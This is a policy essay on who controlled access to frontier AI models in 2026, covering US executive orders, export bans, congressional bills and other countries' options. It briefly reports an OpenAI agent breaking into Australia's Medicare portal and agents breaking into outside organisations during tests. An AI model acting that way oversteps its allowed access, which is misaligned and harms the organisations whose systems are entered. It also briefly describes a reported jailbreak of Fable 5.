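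The standard protects people who apply for access, but not patients whose hospital is at risk. Developers could partly make up for this at each review date by publishing how many organisations of each kind they admitted and refused, what misuse they found and which flaws users repaired. They could also invite objections from outsiders before renewing the rules. A group of small hospitals could then point out, for example, that nobody had checked the software they all depend on.

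## The United States government: restricting access in 2026

In 2026 President Donald Trump's administration began to influence who could use the strongest American models, although it opposed new regulation of AI and Congress had passed no law for this purpose. It barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own, and set up a review of new models under rules it has not published. Critics call this licensing, meaning that a company may release a model only with the government's permission. The White House denies that companies need permission.

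The table shows who made each decision and what anyone else could do about it.

| Date (2026) | Step | Who decided | Authority | What the government made public | Who could appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on a voluntary review of strong models | The president | His general powers | The full text | Nobody, because the order creates no enforceable rights |
| 12 June | Ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Export controls | That it had sent Anthropic a letter | Anthropic, on narrow grounds |
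| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None, since it was a request | That companies need no permission | Nobody, because officially nobody had refused anything |
| Early August | Framework for the review | Several agencies | The June order | None of its rules | Not known |
| 29 September | Accord on safety controls | The president and six companies | None | The two-page text | Nobody, because it has no legal force |

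### The order of 2 June

The administration had reportedly intervened earlier by refusing to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos Preview. No law required Anthropic to ask, but a company that deals with the government in many other ways has reasons to accept a refusal. On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing, Trump signed an executive order on how agencies should deal with models of this kind. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress but cannot create new law.

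Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology industry leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The Washington Times (2026) named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the reported opponents and OpenAI as a reported supporter. The final order cut the time for government review to 30 days. Companies had apparently feared that a longer review would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. These concerns are reasonable, but rural hospitals also had a stake in the length of the review, and their directors usually have no direct access to the president.

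In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review that works as follows.

- The government measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether the model is strong enough to be a "covered frontier model".
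- The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate", but the order doesn't set a number of places or a budget for them.

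Before the May draft, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it in the United States. The order seems to reject this idea, because under one clause, nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

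This clause limits only what agencies can do under that section of the order, which is less than both sides later suggested. Another clause expressly preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could restrict a model under export law ten days later without breaking the wording of the order. A company could not have sued over a breach anyway, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

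### The ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had launched Fable 5, the version for the general public, three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern.

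Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. The directive therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

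Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. By its account, the government gave only verbal evidence, and the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed only a few minor flaws, all already known. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any jailbreak. This was an argument about marginal risk, meaning the risk Fable 5 added to that from models already on the market. Anthropic added that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, although it expected that someone eventually would.

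Officials gave the public no way to check Anthropic's account. In its opening report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes a US official confirming that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, but no official reasons for it. The Digital Policy Alert database bases its entry on Anthropic's statement, which it labels "Non-official". Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told the company, or feared that a small gap in the safeguards would soon become a large one.

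The US government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Cooperating with a voluntary review evidently does not guarantee that a developer will be allowed to keep its model on the market.

Access to Mythos 5 returned only in part at first. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, after the ban had lasted 18 days. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the same end date.

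### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before the ban ended, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

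OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. Altman called this "bad news" and said that the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Axios' source said the government had approved them, whereas OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. If the government's approval was required, officials could veto a partner rather than only object to one.

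The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer the center's questions. In early July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official objected to the report, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

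### Gold Eagle and the August framework

In the June order, Trump had also called for a clearinghouse through which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate their searches for software flaws. The Treasury was to form the clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Without coordination, fifty organisations could scan the same program with the same model and send its maintainers fifty reports of one flaw. Someone also needs to check the reports and decide which repairs are most urgent.

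Partners reportedly need the government's approval. The government has good reason to vet anyone who will see a list of unrepaired flaws. But if approval also determines who can work with the strongest models, officials are making the same choice as a developer that picks its partners, and applicants need to know the officials' criteria for the same reasons they need to know a developer's.

The review of new models was due at the beginning of August. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework early that month but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for information about it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked the president on 9 September to release it. They ranged from the progressive Public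 Citizen to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets and small government.

The coalition accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but argued that the standards, requirements and structure should be public. On competition, it said that if only the largest companies see the framework, they can design their models and paperwork to fit it, while a small laboratory or an open-weight developer has to guess. It also said that members of Congress could hardly write a law on the subject without seeing how the existing system worked.

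### The September Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Under the accord, as described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers of control.

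1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duties, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. It also does not cover who should get access to a model, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work perfectly even if the company refuses every small hospital that applies.

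The director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force that is following up on the Accord. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that, by the end of the year, each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The last commitment is weaker. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says only that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same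 date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outside audit is finished.

### Whether this is licensing

The text of the June order supports the White House's position, as does much of what followed. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both ended within three weeks, and the Accord leaves companies in charge of their own controls. According to Axios' source, OpenAI was already working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 before the ban on Anthropic's models, so fear of similar treatment cannot be the whole reason it cooperated. Anthropic had taken part in the government's tests before the ban, so the ban was not obviously a punishment for refusing a review.

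The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replies that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together amount to one. Officials set the standards a model must meet, influence who gets it early, and can in practice determine when the public gets it. After the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer knew that refusing could lead to the same outcome. The think tank says that experts across the political spectrum share this description. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) likewise wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in an AI policy newsletter, that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

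If a developer declined a request and released its model anyway, the government's response could settle the matter, but no such case has come to light. For now, the critics seem closer to the truth about the strongest models, because OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted to make until officials had finished testing. There is no sign that developers need permission to release ordinary models.

The system lacks some of the protections of real licensing. A drug company that applies to the FDA knows which evidence it must submit, receives reasons for a refusal and can challenge the decision. The White House insists that it grants no permission, which may be legally correct, but this means that a developer that follows an informal request has no decision to appeal.

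### An elected government as decision-maker

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who gets a dangerous model. Citizens elect the president and can later vote him or his party out. The government is also responsible for patients whose hospital is at risk, while a developer answers mainly to investors and customers. Officials who delay a model to protect those patients may represent them better than anyone at the company does.

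Democracy requires some equality among citizens at an essential stage of the decision, so a secret and arbitrary act is not democratic even when an elected government takes it. Voters elected Trump in 2024, when no model like Mythos existed and AI was one issue among many. They voted again in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, but still had not seen the framework for reviewing models. An election gives citizens control over a policy only if they can find out what the policy is. The link between the voters and the decision depends on laws, legislators and courts, and in 2026 most of these were weak or missing.

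The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has the best statutory basis, because Congress passed the export-control laws and gave the executive wide powers under them. It is less clear whether legislators meant those powers to cover a hosted model with hundreds of millions of users. The request to OpenAI needed no statute, since officials may ask a company for anything lawful, but that is also why such requests are troubling. By combining a broad power with informal requests, the government can restrict models in ways that Congress has never debated.

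The government has published almost no criteria. The NSA's threshold is classified, so outsiders do not know what a model must do to pass, although officials may share their assessments with developers. The government's letter to Anthropic did not state the specific concern. By October, security researchers could read the conditions for each tier of Anthropic's own access programme, but Anthropic could not read the government's conditions for releasing a model.

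Whether the government treated companies equally is harder to judge. It banned two Anthropic models after their release, while OpenAI agreed to delay the release of one model by 13 days. Axios' source said that all models of that calibre get the same scrutiny, but Anthropic said that GPT-5.5, which the ban did not cover, could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were stronger than GPT-5.5 and may have justified more caution, so none of this proves retaliation. Published criteria would let the government show that it had applied the same test to both companies. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access before an election and refuses it to the other, a scenario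 that is plausible without such criteria.

Congress could oversee the system through hearings, its control of the budget and new laws, but so far it has mostly sent letters. Courts are in an even weaker position. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for the Commerce Department's controls, exempts decisions under it from the ordinary procedure for reviewing federal agency actions. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but few such cases would finish within 18 days. A company may also hesitate to sue an administration that will soon examine its next model.

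The 2026 decisions were therefore democratic only in a limited sense. Elected leaders and their appointees made the decisions, but citizens and their representatives had little chance to influence or judge them. The June ban targeted foreigners, who had no vote.

### The case for speed and secrecy

Some of this secrecy is justified. If officials explain a ban by publishing a working jailbreak, more people can use it. Developers who know the exact questions in a test can train a model to do well or badly on them. Companies will share less with the government if their trade secrets might appear in a public report.

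The government needs to be able to act quickly because a hosted model can reach millions of people on its first day, while Congress can take months to pass even an uncontroversial bill. If a tester discovers on a Friday afternoon that a new model will help anyone break into water utilities, someone should be able to stop it that evening. The main critics of the ban agree. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

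An emergency justifies a short restriction much more easily than a long one. Suppose, with invented figures, that halting a model costs its users $10 million a day and might prevent an attack that would cost $3 billion. A 14-day halt costs $140 million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of the attack by at least about 5 percentage points. A six-month halt costs about $1.8 billion, so it must lower the probability by about 60 points. Officials can reasonably act on weak evidence for two weeks, but they need much better evidence to continue. By then they have had time to collect it and show it to a judge.

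The need for secrecy does not cover everything the administration has withheld. The government can keep its test questions secret and still publish which abilities it tests for, who makes the decision and how long a review takes. It can also publish how a company can object, since that information would be of little use to criminals.

### Proposals in Congress

Most of the proposed remedies would keep the government's power to block a model but limit that power. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It wants the same safeguards to apply to restrictions on open-weight models, whatever law the government uses.

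Several bills would go some way towards this. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Power over releases | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | The government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge this in federal court | Talks at a standstill in late September |
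| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Advanced models would need approval before release | New in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | The government could block dangerous models | Discussion draft, December |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The government could block dangerous models, under less detailed rules than in the other two House and Senate bills | Revised version |

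The Senate draft had the most powerful sponsors, since Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs the committee responsible. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They also wanted to override state laws on AI. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said the committee could now take up a bill only between the election and the new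 Congress.

Other attempts also failed that month. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September, the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass another AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) links the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition to regulation.

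The three bills whose proposals were published in December are stronger than their predecessors. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and that none would override stricter state laws. But bills lapse if Congress has not passed them when its term ends in early January, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. The December proposals are therefore best seen as opening positions for the next Congress.

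The MONITOR Act would openly create the licensing that critics accuse the administration of practising in secret. A licence under a published law, with rules that Congress has debated, would meet more of the conditions for a democratic decision than a telephone call to OpenAI. But every advanced model would need approval, including harmless ones, and small developers would struggle most with the paperwork. A power to block only models that fail a test would burden them less, provided that the government had enough access to discover a dangerous model in time.

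A new regulator might not be independent either. The Commerce Department issued the June ban, and the president can dismiss its secretary at any time. A law could help by making each emergency restriction expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it. It could also require the government to publish a short explanation within days, leaving out dangerous details.

Court review, as the Senate negotiators described it, would protect developers. A company could go to court if officials blocked its model, but a hospital could not necessarily do so if officials allowed the release of a dangerous model or stopped the hospital from using one it needed. Congress could give outsiders such as hospitals a formal chance to submit evidence before a restriction becomes permanent or a covered model goes on general release. Otherwise, courts will hear only from the government and the company, even though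 most of the risk falls on others.

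## Countries without a frontier developer: securing access and a voice

Few countries have a company that can build a frontier model. The others can depend on such a model, suffer harm from it, and still have no vote when companies and foreign officials decide who gets access. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke into the web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that OpenAI discovered this in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australians do not elect OpenAI's directors or the US officials who supervise the company.

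Görgen is mainly concerned about the Global South, whose governments were absent in September when AI companies and the White House agreed that the companies would largely police themselves. If an AI agent gets into a ministry's systems in Canberra, the ministry can at least expect an apology and some press coverage, while a poorer country with fewer security experts might never learn that an agent had been in its systems.

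### The June cut-off seen from abroad

Washington's ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that countries can also lose access they already have. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer use the models.

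The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly anyone had come to depend on it. Shamir (2026) adds in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, that open models were only months behind, and that European public services had not yet built American models deeply into their work. Shamir makes an exception for cyber defence, where a slightly weaker model can miss the flaw that an attacker finds. The same ban in two years, on a model that runs hospital appointments, could do far more harm.

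Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview. Constantin concludes that the export rule, rather than merit, determined who kept access.

Friendly governments had little influence. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had his officials spend a weekend asking the White House for an exemption, but a source put the chance of getting one at zero, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. European leaders met Trump and the heads of the AI companies at a G7 summit that month but did not discuss the directive, according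 to RUSI.

European politicians called the ban a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, objects that it may have been a response, perhaps an excessive one, to a legitimate worry about cybersecurity, and should not be read as a deliberate move against Europe. That is plausible, since the ban also affected Anthropic's own foreign staff and, in practice, every American customer. But a country that depends on a foreign model can lose access whatever the motive, and the Commerce Department can withdraw it again when it sees fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) pointed out after the ban ended.

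### Four ways to respond

The government of a country without a frontier developer can regulate the supplier, fund its own model, adopt an open-weight model from abroad, or negotiate for access. Most large countries do several of these at once.

| Response | Cost | Capability | Independence | Who controls it inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over suppliers | Regulators' salaries, companies' paperwork | That of the frontier, while the supplier stays | Low, since a regulator can block a model but not obtain one | A regulator, under a published law |
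| National or public model | Under $1 million to adapt an existing model, many billions to attempt the frontier | Mostly well behind, sometimes good in local languages | High for the finished model, lower for chips and cloud services | The ministry, university or contractor that runs it |
| Foreign open-weight model | Computing power and skilled staff | A few months behind the frontier | High for the downloaded version, none over the next | Whoever runs the copy |
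| Negotiated access | Officials' time and whatever they concede | Near the frontier, perhaps a version behind | Very low | The agency that makes the agreement |

### Legal power over suppliers

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any government without a leading developer at home. Its AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

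The Commission acts through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity.

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, if that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market.

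During these talks, a developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that refuses to provide information or give access for an evaluation, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

By September the Commission had asked selected developers, which it did not name, about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) calls this the first reported use of the new powers. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to a report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, and the AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Some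 lawyers argue that the office has no authority over such tests because the Act exempts research. If they are right, Europe's law is weakest in the situation Australia faced, where a model did damage before it went on sale.

RUSI contrasts the EU with the United States, where the threshold for reviewing a model is classified. European developers and voters can read which powers the AI Office has and when it may use them, and the voters' elected representatives in the European Parliament helped pass the law. Outsiders also advise on the system but don't make the decisions. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*, a panel of 60 experts gives opinions on risks, and a forum of 174 members from universities, business and civil society offers advice.

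The European Commission's AI Office is short of staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in spring 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

The Commission can order a company to take a model off the European market, but it cannot order the company to offer one, and it cannot overrule a US export ban. Its main threat would also deprive Europeans of the model. That threat works only because the European market is so large, and a developer facing the same demands from Uruguay could stop selling there.

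The Act's exemption for open-source models matters to countries that hope to build on them. A developer qualifies by publishing the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free licence that allows commercial use. It then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption, and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to carry such risk. A university with a modest model therefore avoids most of the paperwork. Developers of the strongest open-weight models probably have the same duties as OpenAI, though these are harder to enforce once copies of a model are in circulation.

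### National and public models

Switzerland's Apertus is the clearest example of a model that public institutions built from scratch. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre published its weights, training data and code in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from more than 1,000 languages. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the European threshold, so Apertus should keep the exemption. Its makers reported that it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, but those models were far from the frontier.

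Latam-GPT cost much less, reportedly about $550,000, which is less than a frontier developer spends in a few hours. A Chilean research centre led the work with institutions across Latin America, and Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced the model in February 2026. It was meant to know the region's history, law and ways of speaking, which American models often get wrong. The team reportedly trained the first version on Amazon's cloud, so the project still relied on an American company's computers. RUSI notes that the project has links to the region's first supercomputing centre, which could reduce that dependence.

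Singapore's SEA-LION models, built for the languages of South-East Asia, are part of a national programme for which the government set aside 70 million Singapore dollars. The programme's researchers have mostly adapted other developers' open models, first American ones and more recently Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported that the Qwen version led open models of moderate size on their own test of the region's languages. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, because training an existing model on Burmese or Tamil text costs far less than teaching a model to reason from scratch. But Singapore still depends on other developers to publish the next base model.

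None of these would replace Mythos for a team that defends a power grid. Countries that want a frontier model have to spend far more. Britain announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit in April and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware in June, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). Yet the head of Civo, a British cloud company, told Chandler that 90 per cent of the government's cloud spending goes to large American providers. Civo wants that business for itself, but such spending does contradict the government's sovereign AI policy.

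The European Commission's sovereignty package of June 2026 aims for €422 billion (about $490 billion) of investment over ten years. Nolan reports that the Commission has not decided where the money will come from. Even if the full amount is raised, about $49 billion a year would have to cover chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software for the whole EU. Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, according to Shamir's figures, and its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

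Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questions whether the AI race is worth running. She told Nolan that Europe could develop smaller, more efficient models, and that closing a gap of a few percentage points may not justify the cost. Her argument seems right for schools, courts and most offices, but less convincing for cyber defence.

### Chinese and other open-weight models

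A government that does not want to build a model can download an open-weight one. Nobody can cut off access to the copy, a protection that users of Fable 5 lacked in June, and the best open-weight models are much stronger than anything a small country could train. RUSI expects American restrictions to push more countries towards open-weight models, and mentions that Huawei already markets the Chinese company DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

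The government must still find computing power and people who can run the model. It also inherits the choices the developer made in training. Chinese rules require AI services offered to the public to uphold the state's political values, so a ministry that puts a Chinese model into schools should test the model's answers about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre. Because the ministry has the weights, it can retrain the model where those answers fail.

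The supply of new versions is less secure. Chinese companies publish weights because it suits their business or their government, and that may change. The United States could also make such models awkward to use. Chandler reports that American officials have considered blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. *Dependence Day?* (2026), a response to the June ban from the French AI and Digital Council, a public advisory body, warns that talk of existential risk is already encouraging developers to restrict access to their best models. If open releases stopped, a country that had relied on them would still have a working model, but it would gradually become obsolete.

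For most countries, an open-weight model is still the best protection against losing access. A health service could use a hosted American model every day and keep an open-weight one installed and tested as a backup. This would cost far less than building a national frontier model, and it would have made the June cut-off only an inconvenience.

### Negotiated access

The EU's attempt to get access to Mythos shows how slow negotiation can be. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, only in late May. Early reports treated the offer as access already granted, but Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that in June the two sides were still discussing how to keep the model secure on European premises. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that they also had to settle how much access Anthropic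 would have to EU systems. The US ban followed, and when it ended, Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations.

ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, for defence only and without the newer version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider told reporters that Britain's AISI, one of the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, had not received version 5.1 either. The defenders' head start of about half a year, counted from April, had almost run out by September.

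Negotiators do better when they have more than one supplier. While the Mythos talks continued, the EU obtained OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). A second American supplier helps when one company refuses to make a deal, but it doesn't protect against the US government, which could restrict access to all these models with one order.

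Shamir suggests that Europe could gain more bargaining power by hosting data centres for AI companies, which are short of computing power. The machines that make advanced chips come from the Netherlands, and much of the rest of the supply chain runs through Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Shamir also proposes that these countries could buy access together and share the work of evaluating models, much as several governments jointly built the Eurofighter jet. One strong objection to hosting data centres, from a reader of Shamir's essay, is that the June ban worked because Anthropic obeys the US government, and that it would obey just as promptly if its servers were in Finland.

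Contracts could help a little. RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe. A government could ask AI companies to make the same promise and to give advance notice of any withdrawal. But a court would probably rule too late to help in a cut-off as short as the one in June.

Negotiated access also gives the public the least say. Officials and a company settle the terms in private, and a regional hospital has no obvious way to ask for its software to be checked first. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for structured access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. Publishing the rules for who may use that platform would be an easy improvement.

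### What international bodies have decided

No international body has given any country a right to use a frontier model. The closest attempt came from India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The presidents of France and Brazil attended, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration. It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes wider access to the basic resources for building and using AI.

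The charter is non-binding. It covers the democratisation of use and development, but despite its name, it gives nobody a vote on how companies or governments restrict a model. Civil society critics objected that the summit produced only voluntary promises and gave company executives too prominent a role. When the United States cut off foreign users four months later, the countries that had endorsed the declaration could not cite any commitment the ban had broken.

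Governments made firmer arrangements about the supply of chips. At the summit India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure that supply. The EU and several European governments joined in June, while the White House was still restricting their access to models. A manager at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments will work with the American system where they can and "build around what we can't".

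The United Nations includes more countries but has even less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the dialogue's first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The US government voted against appointing the panel's members. All member states may take part in the dialogue, and companies and civil society can contribute, but it ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. It also covers only non-military AI. The United States justified its June ban on national security grounds, so the one forum open to every country was badly placed to discuss the year's most important decision on access.

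China presents itself as the alternative. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution that called for helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure and had more than 140 sponsors. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, and its premier warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. So far, poorer countries have gained more from the model weights that Chinese companies publish than from these initiatives. The new organisation could give their governments a seat, but any voice for their citizens would depend on how each government treats them at home, and China, the host, does not hold competitive national elections.

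### National control and democratic control

Supporters of sovereign AI often speak as if national control of a model meant control by the people. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio told *Fortune* that AI sovereignty is "a question of democracy" because no country should use technology to dominate others. That is a good argument for equality between countries, but it does not concern equality among the people within a country.

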